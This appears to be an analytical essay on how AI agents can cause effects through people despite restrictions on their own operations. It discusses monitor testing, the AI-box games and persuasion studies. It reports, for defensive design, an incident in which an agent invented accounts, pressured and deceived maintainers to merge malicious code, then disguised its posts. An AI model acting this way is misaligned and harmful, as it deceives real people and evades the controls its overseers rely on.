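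The same problem is harder with messages to people, because the recipient's replies are part of the sequence and much of what the recipient does next is unmonitored.

### Testing a monitor on old incidents

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity.

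A replay is easy to run, and it is realistic because the situations really happened. But a model doesn't behave identically each time, so it may not repeat the action the monitor is supposed to catch. OpenAI gave no detection rate. It had also designed the safeguards in response to these same failures, so the replay is a better test of the repair than of how the monitor will handle new kinds of failure.

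The severity ratings deserve some caution too. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran. A monitor's test score should probably count the harm an action would have done, since a similar command may run successfully another time.

Attacks that the monitor's developers have never seen are a stronger test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the reviewer in Claude Code. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version would have caught.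 Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo wrote the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate for everyday traffic.

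## Why blocking an agent's own actions leaves other people's actions open

Even a perfect egress control on an agent would not stop a person from opening a connection at the agent's request, and agents often write to people with far more access than they have.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. The restriction covers operations that the agent performs.
2. Some people can perform the forbidden operation.
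3. The agent can communicate with at least one of these people, directly or through its output.
4. At least one of the people it can reach may do what it asks or suggests.

It follows that the restriction does not bound the agent's effects.

No egress control on an agent blocks other people's actions. A proxy around the agent's sandbox never receives the administrator's traffic, and the administrator's credentials are supposed to work.

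Some person has access to almost anything a deployer would want to protect, because somebody has to maintain it. An encrypted archive is an exception if the deployer has destroyed the only key, because then nobody can open it on the agent's behalf.

The third premise is easy to underestimate, because even an agent with no email or chat access produces work that a person will probably read. For example, the agent can write a comment in a code file telling a developer to change a setting. A deployer could make this premise false by letting nobody see the agent's work, but would then have little reason to run the agent.

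The fourth premise is the only one that depends on how people behave. It requires only that someone may comply, so the argument shows that the deployer can't count on the restriction to prevent the effect, but not how often the effect will happen. The agent doesn't need to be malicious or unusually persuasive, since one that writes an accurate ticket to a cooperative colleague satisfies all four premises.

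### A graph of who can cause what

The argument is easier to apply as a graph with a point for each agent, program, person and thing. An arrow runs from X to Y if X can cause Y to act or, when Y is a thing such as a database, to change. The agent can affect the database only if a path of arrows leads from the agent to the database.

Say the coding agent is preparing an update that keeps failing because of an old column in the customer database. The graph looks like this:

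```
agent --> database                                    (deleted)
agent --> ticket system --> administrator --> database
```

The deployer has blocked the database's address and withheld its password, so the agent cannot change the database directly. The agent files a ticket asking for a column to be deleted, the ticket system emails the administrator, and the administrator deletes it. The database ends up as it would have if the agent had made the change itself. Neither log contains a violation, because the proxy's log shows a permitted request to the ticket system and the database's log shows an authorised change by an administrator.

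An agent can also use a ticket to regain the direct access that was blocked. If the ticket asks for a database password and the administrator supplies one, the agent can make its next change without asking anyone.

To separate the agent from the database completely, the deployer has to cut every path, which in this graph means deleting one of the three remaining arrows. Either the agent can't file tickets, the administrator never hears about them, or the administrator can't change the database. Few companies would accept any of these. The deployer can instead guard an arrow, keeping it but allowing only some of the actions it makes possible. For example, the ticket system could hold any request for a database change until someone has checked it, or the database could refuse to delete anything without a second person's approval.

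The best place for a guard depends on the shape of the graph. If the agent can reach each of three administrators by ticket, email and chat, there are nine arrows from channels to administrators but only three from the agent to the channels. If the administrators have to make all their changes through one tool, there is only one arrow into the database. A guard on that arrow covers every route to the database, including routes nobody has thought of, but it doesn't protect anything else the administrators can access. Guards on the three arrows leaving the agent would help protect everything, but they would have to evaluate free text.

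### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes a program's permissions, which determine what it may do directly, from its authority, which covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. Similarly, deleting the arrow from agent to database removes the agent's permission but leaves its authority in place.

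Bob's authority depends on both the arrows and how Alice behaves. An analyst who looks only at the arrows has to assume the worst about every program. If there is no path, Bob can't get the text through any channel in the model (Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels). If there is a path, he might get it, and to rule that out the analyst needs to know something about Alice, such as that she never forwards this file. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds, based on a small programming language.

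The path through the administrator is possible but not certain. If a program were in that position, an analyst could read its code and perhaps establish that it never deletes a column, but a person can't be checked this way. Miller and Shapiro's model covers only programs and places people in an external world. An analyst who extends the graph to people can still find possible paths but loses most of the ways to rule them out. The closest substitute for reading code is a firm procedure, such as the two-person rule.

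Authority can also grow without anyone editing a policy. Alan Karp makes this point in *Permity*, a mailing-list discussion of the two terms, in a reply to Nicol (2026). If object A may call object B, and B updates a database in response, A has the authority to make that update. If B's behaviour changes, A's authority changes too, even though A's permission stays the same. By this reasoning, a company gives its agent more authority when it replaces a careful administrator with a hurried one.

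### Six ways of acting through someone else

An agent can get the column removed in several ways, and some are much more acceptable than others:

| Kind | What the agent does | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest request | Files a ticket that gives the real reason | When the recipient has the right to decide |
| Misleading request | Gives a false reason, or leaves out the one that matters | Only in a security exercise that the organisation has approved |
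| Payment | Hires a contractor to make the change | When the user has approved the spending and the contractor knows what the work is for |
| Pressure | Threatens or publicly attacks the administrator | Never, though a polite reminder is fine |
| User as go-between | Gives the user a command to run | When the user understands the command and wants its effect |
| Text for another organisation's AI | Writes a request that an outside company's AI will process | When the request is open and that AI is there to handle such requests |

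Agents make honest requests of people as part of their normal work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that agents ask people to supply missing information, approve irreversible actions, provide credentials and do physical tasks. Deployers generally want this. An agent that reports that it is blocked and asks for help behaves better than one that looks for a way round the block. But an honest request can still go to the wrong person, such as a junior employee who has the password but no authority to approve the change.

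A request can mislead without containing a false statement. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that splits a planned attack into errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event, and gives them to different workers. Each errand is legal and looks harmless, so no worker has a reason to refuse.

Krook's workers are hired, and payment makes such a plan easier to carry out. Zhu and Cai warn that an agent can buy physical presence, access that depends on someone's identity, or social influence, any of which "bypasses the technical boundary of its own runtime". The workers may know very little about who is paying them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs on a marketplace that lets AI agents hire people. Workers could see a task's description but not its purpose. The site labelled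 300 of the jobs as posted by humans, including all 99 that had arrived through its software interfaces. Some of those 99 may have come from people, but workers had no reliable way to tell.

Pressure works by attaching bad consequences to refusal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a volunteer maintainer who rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. An agent can also combine pressure with deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in its July tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code.

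The user is often the easiest person for an agent to act through, because the user trusts the agent and reads what it writes. Some products rely on this route, as Claude Code does for sending out private data. The route is legitimate as long as the user actually makes the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, makes a similar distinction. Its scale runs from AI that helps users clarify their goals and explore options while they keep control of their choices, to AI that may lead them to act in ways that don't express their own values. A user who pastes in a command without understanding it is only formally in control.

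Another organisation's AI can take the administrator's place in the graph. If an outside project uses an AI to sort its tickets, the coding agent's comment may reach that AI before any person sees it, and the AI may have write access to the project. Common protocols now let agents pass tasks to each other, but Zhu and Cai point out that these protocols don't establish trust. Authentication can show who sent a task, but not whether anyone should carry it out. If the deployer's coding agent hides instructions in its comment, it is carrying out a prompt injection attack on the outside project's AI.

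A rule on operations can block some of these routes entirely, for example by refusing connections to payment services. But it can't separate good requests from bad ones on a route that stays open, such as a ticket system, because every request is the same operation, a POST. Reading the text may not be enough either. Suppose a ticket reads "Last night's backup succeeded, so the old column can go." The request is honest if the backup succeeded, but misleading if it failed and the agent knows that. The text is identical in both cases, so someone has to look at the backup to decide whether to allow the request.

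### The AI-box debate

Long before companies deployed AI agents, people were arguing about whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, presented the disagreement as a dialogue. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that an AI more intelligent than any human would persuade the programmers to release it. The first person answers, "I can always just say no."

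Yudkowsky offered to test this with a game. He played the AI, a sceptic played the gatekeeper, and they chatted privately by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky paid a small sum if the gatekeeper had not agreed to release the AI by the end. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July. Both gatekeepers let him out, according to *AI-Box Experiment*, a short history of the games.

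These games are weak evidence about how often people give in, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal". A human played the AI, there were only two games, and the players kept the conversations secret. An encyclopedia entry, *AI-box experiment*, objects that this secrecy is contrary to scientific method. It also quotes Yudkowsky's account of three later games for higher stakes, in which he won the first and lost the other two. Another player, Tuxedage, reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, but found the rules lacking and wrote a different set. The games do show that a person can be sure they will refuse and still give in, even to an opponent with only human intelligence.

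The rules matter more for today's agents than the scores do. After the July game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol that ruled out most of the easy methods. The AI's player could not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that released the AI did not count, and neither did getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. A single gatekeeper had the sole power to release the AI and the right to do so. Yudkowsky also excluded persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", though he noted that a real AI might escape that way if security were lax.

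These restrictions made sense for a dispute about whether an AI could overcome a determined person by argument alone. An agent trying to get a column removed has an easier task, because it can write to the most obliging employee and use tricks as well as arguments. Even if a gatekeeper won every game under Yudkowsky's rules, that would give a deployer little reassurance about a ticket system.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed a more systematic form of confinement, an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In the graph, an oracle has one arrow left, to the person who asks the questions. The designer can't delete that arrow, because people consult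 an oracle to act on its answers. There is therefore still a path from the oracle to anything the questioner can do.

Both texts describe hypothetical developers who are trying to keep an AI shut in. Today's deployers open several channels because a connected agent is more useful. The agent can therefore have effects through people without first persuading anyone to release it.

### People can refuse

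A path through a competent administrator is preferable to a direct connection, because the administrator can read a ticket, find it odd and close it. But people need a reason to refuse a request, and they have to be paying attention. Krook's workers have no reason to refuse, and most of the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment let a dangerous command through.

An agent is also more likely to succeed if it asks more people. If each person has a 2% chance of agreeing to a bad request, and the agent asks 50 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This assumes that the 50 decide independently. In practice, they might warn each other, which would lower the figure, or the agent might learn from each refusal and write a better request, which would raise it.

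A better version of the objection relies on institutions. A poster in a forum thread called *The AI Box Experiment* pointed out that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. The poster's explanation was that a prisoner has to convince a system with checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal jailers, which can be much harder than convincing one person. Yudkowsky had suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers but left those games to others. The comparison supports putting a guard on the arrow into the database, where a procedure can require more than one person to agree. It works less well for requests that nobody recognises as important. Prison staff know who the prisoners are and what release means, while an administrator with 40 tickets to clear may not notice that one came from an agent that isn't supposed to touch the database.

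### Free choice and responsibility

Another objection is that an adult who freely chooses to act is responsible for the result, so the administrator is responsible for the effect and the agent is not. English law gives this some support. WLR Daily's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) reports a House of Lords ruling that a person who supplies a drug is never guilty of manslaughter if the person who freely takes it and dies is "a fully-informed and responsible adult".

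This addresses who is to blame, but a deployer who wants to protect a database needs to know what can happen to it, since the column is lost no matter who is at fault.

Even as a view about blame, the objection covers only some cases. The ruling requires a fully informed adult, and someone who acts on a misleading ticket is not fully informed. Krook discusses an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder because the wife was an "innocent agent", a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime. In such cases, responsibility falls on whoever arranged the act. If an AI arranged it, Krook argues, there may be no one to hold responsible, since the law does not treat an AI as a person who can be guilty and its user may not have intended or foreseen the crime.

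A pollution case fits the deployer's position better. A company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, and an unknown person opened the tap and let the fuel run into a river. According to Oxford University Press's notes on criminal cases, the House of Lords asked whether the stranger's act was normal or extraordinary, not whether it was free, and found it normal. The case doesn't settle who would be liable for an agent's ticket, because the offence was causing pollution and, according to the notes, the decision appears inconsistent with others. But the judges' question is the right one for a deployer to ask about a design. It is normal for an administrator to carry out a reasonable-looking request, so the deployer should plan for it.

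### Useful work goes through people

The last objection is that if effects through people are a problem, the deployer would have to forbid all of them, and then the agent could do nothing useful. An agent opens a pull request so that a maintainer will merge it, and files a bug report so that somebody will fix the bug. Even a summary is worth writing only if it might change what its reader does.

These objections are correct, but they don't refute the argument, which is only that limiting an agent's operations doesn't limit its effects. They do rule out a blanket ban on asking people for help as a remedy. Such a ban could also make things worse, because an agent that may not ask for help has more reason to build a workaround, as agents did in *Permission Denied*, and the administrator would lose the chance to say no.

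The deployer therefore has to decide which effects matter enough to control whether the agent causes them directly or through other people. Besides barring the agent from connecting to the customer database, the deployer has to decide whether the agent may ask for changes to it, whom it may ask, and what that person must check before agreeing. It's probably fine to let the agent ask anyone to change the wording of a help page.

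## Evidence that agents can get people to act

Evidence on how often people comply with an agent's requests is patchy. Real incidents show what an agent tried and who went along with it, but they lack the comparison group that an experiment provides. Most experiments measure opinions or quiz answers, and few measure anything like an administrator approving a change.

### A hired worker in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the best-known early case. Shortly before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested for OpenAI whether the model could acquire resources on its own. In one exercise, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether they were talking to a robot. The testers had told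 the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

In a 2023 essay about the case, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that a researcher had suggested that the model use TaskRabbit and that a person carried out its actions on the web. The case is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could have planned and run the errand alone. It is better evidence about the worker, who suspected the truth, asked about it directly, and accepted an answer they couldn't check. But this was one worker doing a trivial job, and someone with production passwords would have had more reason to insist on proof.

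### The institute's test in July 2026

Three years later, a model did the planning itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability, a capture-the-flag exercise in which the institute ran seven models on two versions of a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking requests. The public cannot get the models in that configuration.

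In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. The institute counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, in a run that lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*. The agent searched the public internet for terms related to the fictional network and found a real open-source project that happened to match. It wrongly concluded that a machine in the test network would install the project's software, and that a malicious change to the project would therefore let the agent in.

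The agent submitted a change that fixed a bug but also contained malicious code. Only the project's maintainers could accept the change. The agent researched them and pressed for approval from the accounts of several people it had invented. It also emailed the maintainers under false names.

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had no connection to the test, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer publicly. The agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and claimed the code was an accidental leftover. A second false account joined the discussion, posing as a user who had independently checked the change and found it safe. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the student didn't realise the accounts belonged to an AI and began to doubt the finding. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment,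 used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change and closed the request.

The institute itself discovered the problem in a different way, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

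That was a fast response, but the hour is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The monitoring was not designed to watch the evaluation itself. Unusual network traffic triggered the alert, so an agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might not have set it off. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that this and other recent incidents had a common failure, a lack of monitoring, but otherwise different causes.

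AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It had resumed most of its evaluation work by the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

### Who went along with the agent

AISI calls the most serious attempts unsuccessful and has found no resulting harm. But the agents did get some people and systems to act:

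| Whom the agent approached | What it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | Approval of the change | Refused |
| The student | An end to the objections | Doubted the finding, then confirmed it |
| People it emailed | Approval, or opening a malicious file | The institute couldn't establish whether they opened the messages |
| GitHub's automatic update service | Not clear | Ran an agent's code in at least 53 isolated containers |
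| Agents in other runs | Cooperation | Found and reused its accounts and instructions |

The student's check shows how a person can extend an agent's reach while behaving sensibly. Gooding reports that when the student ran the code, the agent briefly gained control inside the student's container. The agent didn't escape or obtain any credentials, because the student had chosen a container meant for suspicious code. Running the same code on an ordinary laptop would have given the agent control of the laptop.

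Automated systems were easier to use than people. GitHub's update service processes the files in a project automatically, so it processed the agent's files without the agent having to persuade anyone. There was no sign that the code escaped from those containers either.

The maintainer's refusal shows that human review can work, but it gives almost no indication of how often, because it was one decision on one project and an outsider had already warned the maintainer. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Gooding adds that reviewers often judge a contribution by the contributor's history and by what other users say about it, and an agent can fake both. The warning was useful because it was based on the code, which the agent's false accounts could not change without leaving a record.

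### How much the open network explains

Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had run these agents without network restrictions. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, since the institute had also disabled the classifiers. Mitchell similarly told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of an AI going rogue can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible.

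The criticism of the institute is fair because an agent without internet access could not have emailed anyone, and the institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It concedes that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

The open network explains how an agent could reach a maintainer, but not why it invented people to deceive one. All seven models had open network access, yet one of them accounted for nine of the 10 runs that went wrong. The comparison is imperfect because some runs had faulty instructions and five of the other models had only 44 runs between them.

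Network controls also help an ordinary deployer less than it may seem, because opening pull requests and commenting on them are normal work for a coding agent. A hostname allowlist that included GitHub would have stopped the emails but left the most serious attempt largely intact. To prevent that attempt, the deployer would have needed a rule about which projects the agent may write to, like the request rules described earlier. Even that rule would not protect the maintainers of the projects it allowed.

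### A task with no permitted solution

The institute had also mistakenly given some agents on the harder version of the network the instructions for the easier one, which prohibited the intended way in. This happened in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic said the error made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules.

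Several of the earlier incidents also began with a task the agent couldn't finish by permitted means. AISI thinks the error contributed but doesn't fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Deployers can't rely on avoiding such errors anyway, because real bug reports are often wrong and permissions are often missing.

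The institute also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Its later experiments suggest that an instruction would have helped a great deal but not solved the problem completely.

### Whether the model thought the people were real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident would mostly be a case of mistaking real people for fictional ones, and there would be less reason to expect the same behaviour towards people the model knows to be real. In August, AISI could not determine whether the model believed this and described the evidence as mixed.

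At one point, the smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning stopped summarising and wrote that it would not help with plans involving social engineering. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* says the institute took this as support for reading the main model's reasoning as deceptive. The support is weak because the summariser may have reacted to the plan's content, and a plan to deceive a fictional person contains much the same words as a plan to deceive a real one.

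The institute followed up with experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When an agent's working material gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue the task from each edited summary in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

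With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples.

This is strong evidence against simple mistaken identity. The model could draw the right conclusion from the evidence when asked, but it acted otherwise when it had a task to finish. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, much as Anthropic did after studying the tests that were online by mistake. They also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas an honest but careless reasoner would presumably make some mistakes in the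 other direction. The most common argument in Mythos 5's answers was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is true of many projects run by real people.

The explicit instruction reduced the share of samples with attacks from 100% to 12%, which is a reason to tell agents their limits clearly as well as enforce them.

Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. That result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

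A broader test put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when they are real. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm, so it might attempt one where the obstacles are smaller.

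All of these figures measure attempts. An AI model simulated the outside world, so the figures don't show how many real maintainers would have agreed.

### Experiments on changed opinions

Persuasion experiments instead measure how people respond. The most cited ones used models that are now old, and newer models are probably at least as persuasive when they don't refuse the task.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. The study measured how far participants agreed with a statement after the debate. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the pairs where the two differed. Without them, there was no clear difference between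 GPT-4 and people.

A much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Talking with a model shifted people's views roughly 40–50% more than reading a short message the model had written. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive versions made many factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false than in less persuasive versions.

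Both studies measured how much participants agreed with statements about public policy, and neither asked them to act. Agreeing a little more with a statement commits a participant to nothing and can't get them into trouble, so a ten-point shift on an agreement scale doesn't imply a 10% chance that an administrator would open a firewall port.

The finding about dense, partly false information carries over best. A ticket that cites error messages, version numbers and an earlier decision looks well researched. An administrator who can't check all of it may take the detail as a sign of reliability, which is reasonable with most colleagues but risky with a model.

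### Experiments on choices and clicks

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring behavior. In the study, 1,242 participants in the US took a quiz and earned more for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a persuader who argued for a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it about 46% of the time with the model and 35% with a human. So the model misled people into choosing answers that earned them less, though the amounts were small and participants had little to go on except their own memory and the chat.

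Phishing experiments measure an action directly. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent 101 participants one of four kinds of email and counted who clicked the link:

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
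| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI matched the experts, and both did far better than the generic email. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI's emails could easily be anywhere from 35% to 70%, and the study can't establish that AI and experts are equally good. Clicking a link is also a smaller step than typing in a password, and much smaller than changing a production system.

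Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment is the study that most closely resembles an agent's request to an administrator. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, without any persuasion, when it appeared where they were used to approving things.

### From participants to administrators

Administrators should be harder to mislead than these participants because they can check a claim directly, for example by opening the backup to see whether it exists. A quiz taker can only weigh what the persuader says. Administrators also know their systems, answer for the result, and can ask a colleague. The student in the GitHub case could likewise run the code to check what the false accounts said about it.

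Training in spotting deception may help less than companies hope. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who received it failed simulated phishing tests only 1.7% less often than those who did not. The emails came from people, not AI, and most of the staff were not system administrators. But the study took place at work, which makes it more relevant here than a debate about politics.

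The persuasion experiments may also be testing the wrong thing. They measure whether a model can sway someone who disagrees or would otherwise choose another answer. An administrator processing tickets usually has no view about the old database column, so the agent only has to avoid giving them a reason to stop. How often that works depends mostly on what the administrator checks by default, which none of these experiments measured.

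A company could measure fairly cheaply how often its staff carry out improper requests from an agent. With management's approval, it could have the agent file a few dozen harmless ones among the real requests. Comparing the results with those for identical requests under a colleague's name would show whether people are more or less careful when they know an AI is asking. The student in the GitHub case didn't know, and was arguing with two accounts that both appeared to be people. Carrier Management (2026) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying that the agent had moved from hacking to "interactive deception".

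## Controls on what an agent may say to people

A deployer usually doesn't know how often people would go along with an agent's improper requests, but can still decide whom the agent writes to, how often and in what form. Recipients can also check a request before they act on it. There has been little research on these controls. None of the 17 categories in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* covers messages to people, because the survey is about the layer where an agent's code runs. Much of the practical detail on them comes from companies that sell email services for agents.

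### Approved recipients

A recipient allowlist works much like a network allowlist. Software outside the agent checks every address on a message, including copied and hidden recipients, against a list and refuses the whole message if any address is missing from it. Nylas, an email company, calls this the most effective single safeguard because it refuses unknown addresses by default. The allowlist stops messages to addresses that the model invented or that an attacker planted in a forwarded email. Nylas says most agents only need to reach one or two domains, the deployer's own and a customer's.

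In this design the check runs in the deployer's own application, so the agent must have no other way to reach the mail service. Nylas also offers rules that its mail platform enforces, but those block only listed recipients.

A stricter rule for replies is to have the software copy the recipients from the original email and let the agent write only the body, so hidden instructions in that email can't add an address. But if the attacker sent the email, the reply still goes to the attacker. A deployer can reduce that risk by also restricting who can write to the agent. AgentMail, a similar service, supports this with separate lists for new messages and replies.

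An allowlist doesn't suit an agent whose job is to contact strangers, such as one that writes to sales prospects. An allowlist of domains also doesn't stop an agent from writing to the wrong person at an approved domain. The database administrator works for the same company as the coding agent's user, so a domain allowlist would let the agent's request through. A list of exact addresses is better here because it can limit the agent to writing to its own project's team. A member of that team would then have to take any request to the administrator.

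Public posts have no recipient field to check, so the list has to include the places where an agent may publish. The agent that accused a maintainer of discrimination did so in a blog post, without having to send the maintainer anything. The blog AI Weirdness argues that an agent that can email people or post on their sites "isn't sandboxed anymore".

### No new accounts

Limiting one mailbox does little if the agent can open another. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, investigated a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which a non-profit gives agents their own computers and email accounts. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and one of them sent an unsolicited thank-you letter to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious.

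The organisers responded by telling the agents, in their prompt, not to send unsolicited email. Willison first thought disabling their email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with an unrestricted browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. The instruction is also weak because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, later material can override it. A deployer who wants a firm limit has to block webmail sites and sign-up pages at the proxy. Giving the agent no phone number or payment card also helps, because many services require one to register.

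Blocking new accounts also prevents an agent from inventing supporters. AISI reports that in the July test, the agent that had backed its own code under several false names considered adding another when someone challenged it in public. If an agent has only one account, people can look up what it did before and stop it by blocking that account.

The drawback is that somebody has to set up every account the agent legitimately needs. The restriction also doesn't cover existing accounts, including the user's own if the agent works through it.

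### Why volume matters

If each of n people independently complies with an improper request with probability p, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one person complies | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

An agent that can write to 100 people will probably get at least one of them to agree to a bad request, even if each person turns down 49 out of 50.

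Real decisions are rarely independent. Colleagues have had the same training and may read the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. At one extreme, one request in 50 fools everybody and the rest fool nobody, so asking 100 people has the same 2% chance of success as asking one. At the other extreme, people's mistakes never coincide, so their chances add up to 10% for five people and 100% for 50 or more. A limit of five people therefore keeps the chance between 2% and 10% however their decisions are related, provided that 2% is the right figure for each person. With 100 people, the chance could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

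Message limits set for other purposes are much too loose to limit persuasion. Nylas suggests starting at 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, mainly to stop an agent stuck in a loop. If each person had a 2% chance of complying with a request, and an agent asked 200 people, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would comply. Nylas's sample code also counts messages rather than recipients, so an email to 40 colleagues counts once. To limit persuasion, a deployer should count how many different people an agent has asked for the same thing, across every channel it uses.

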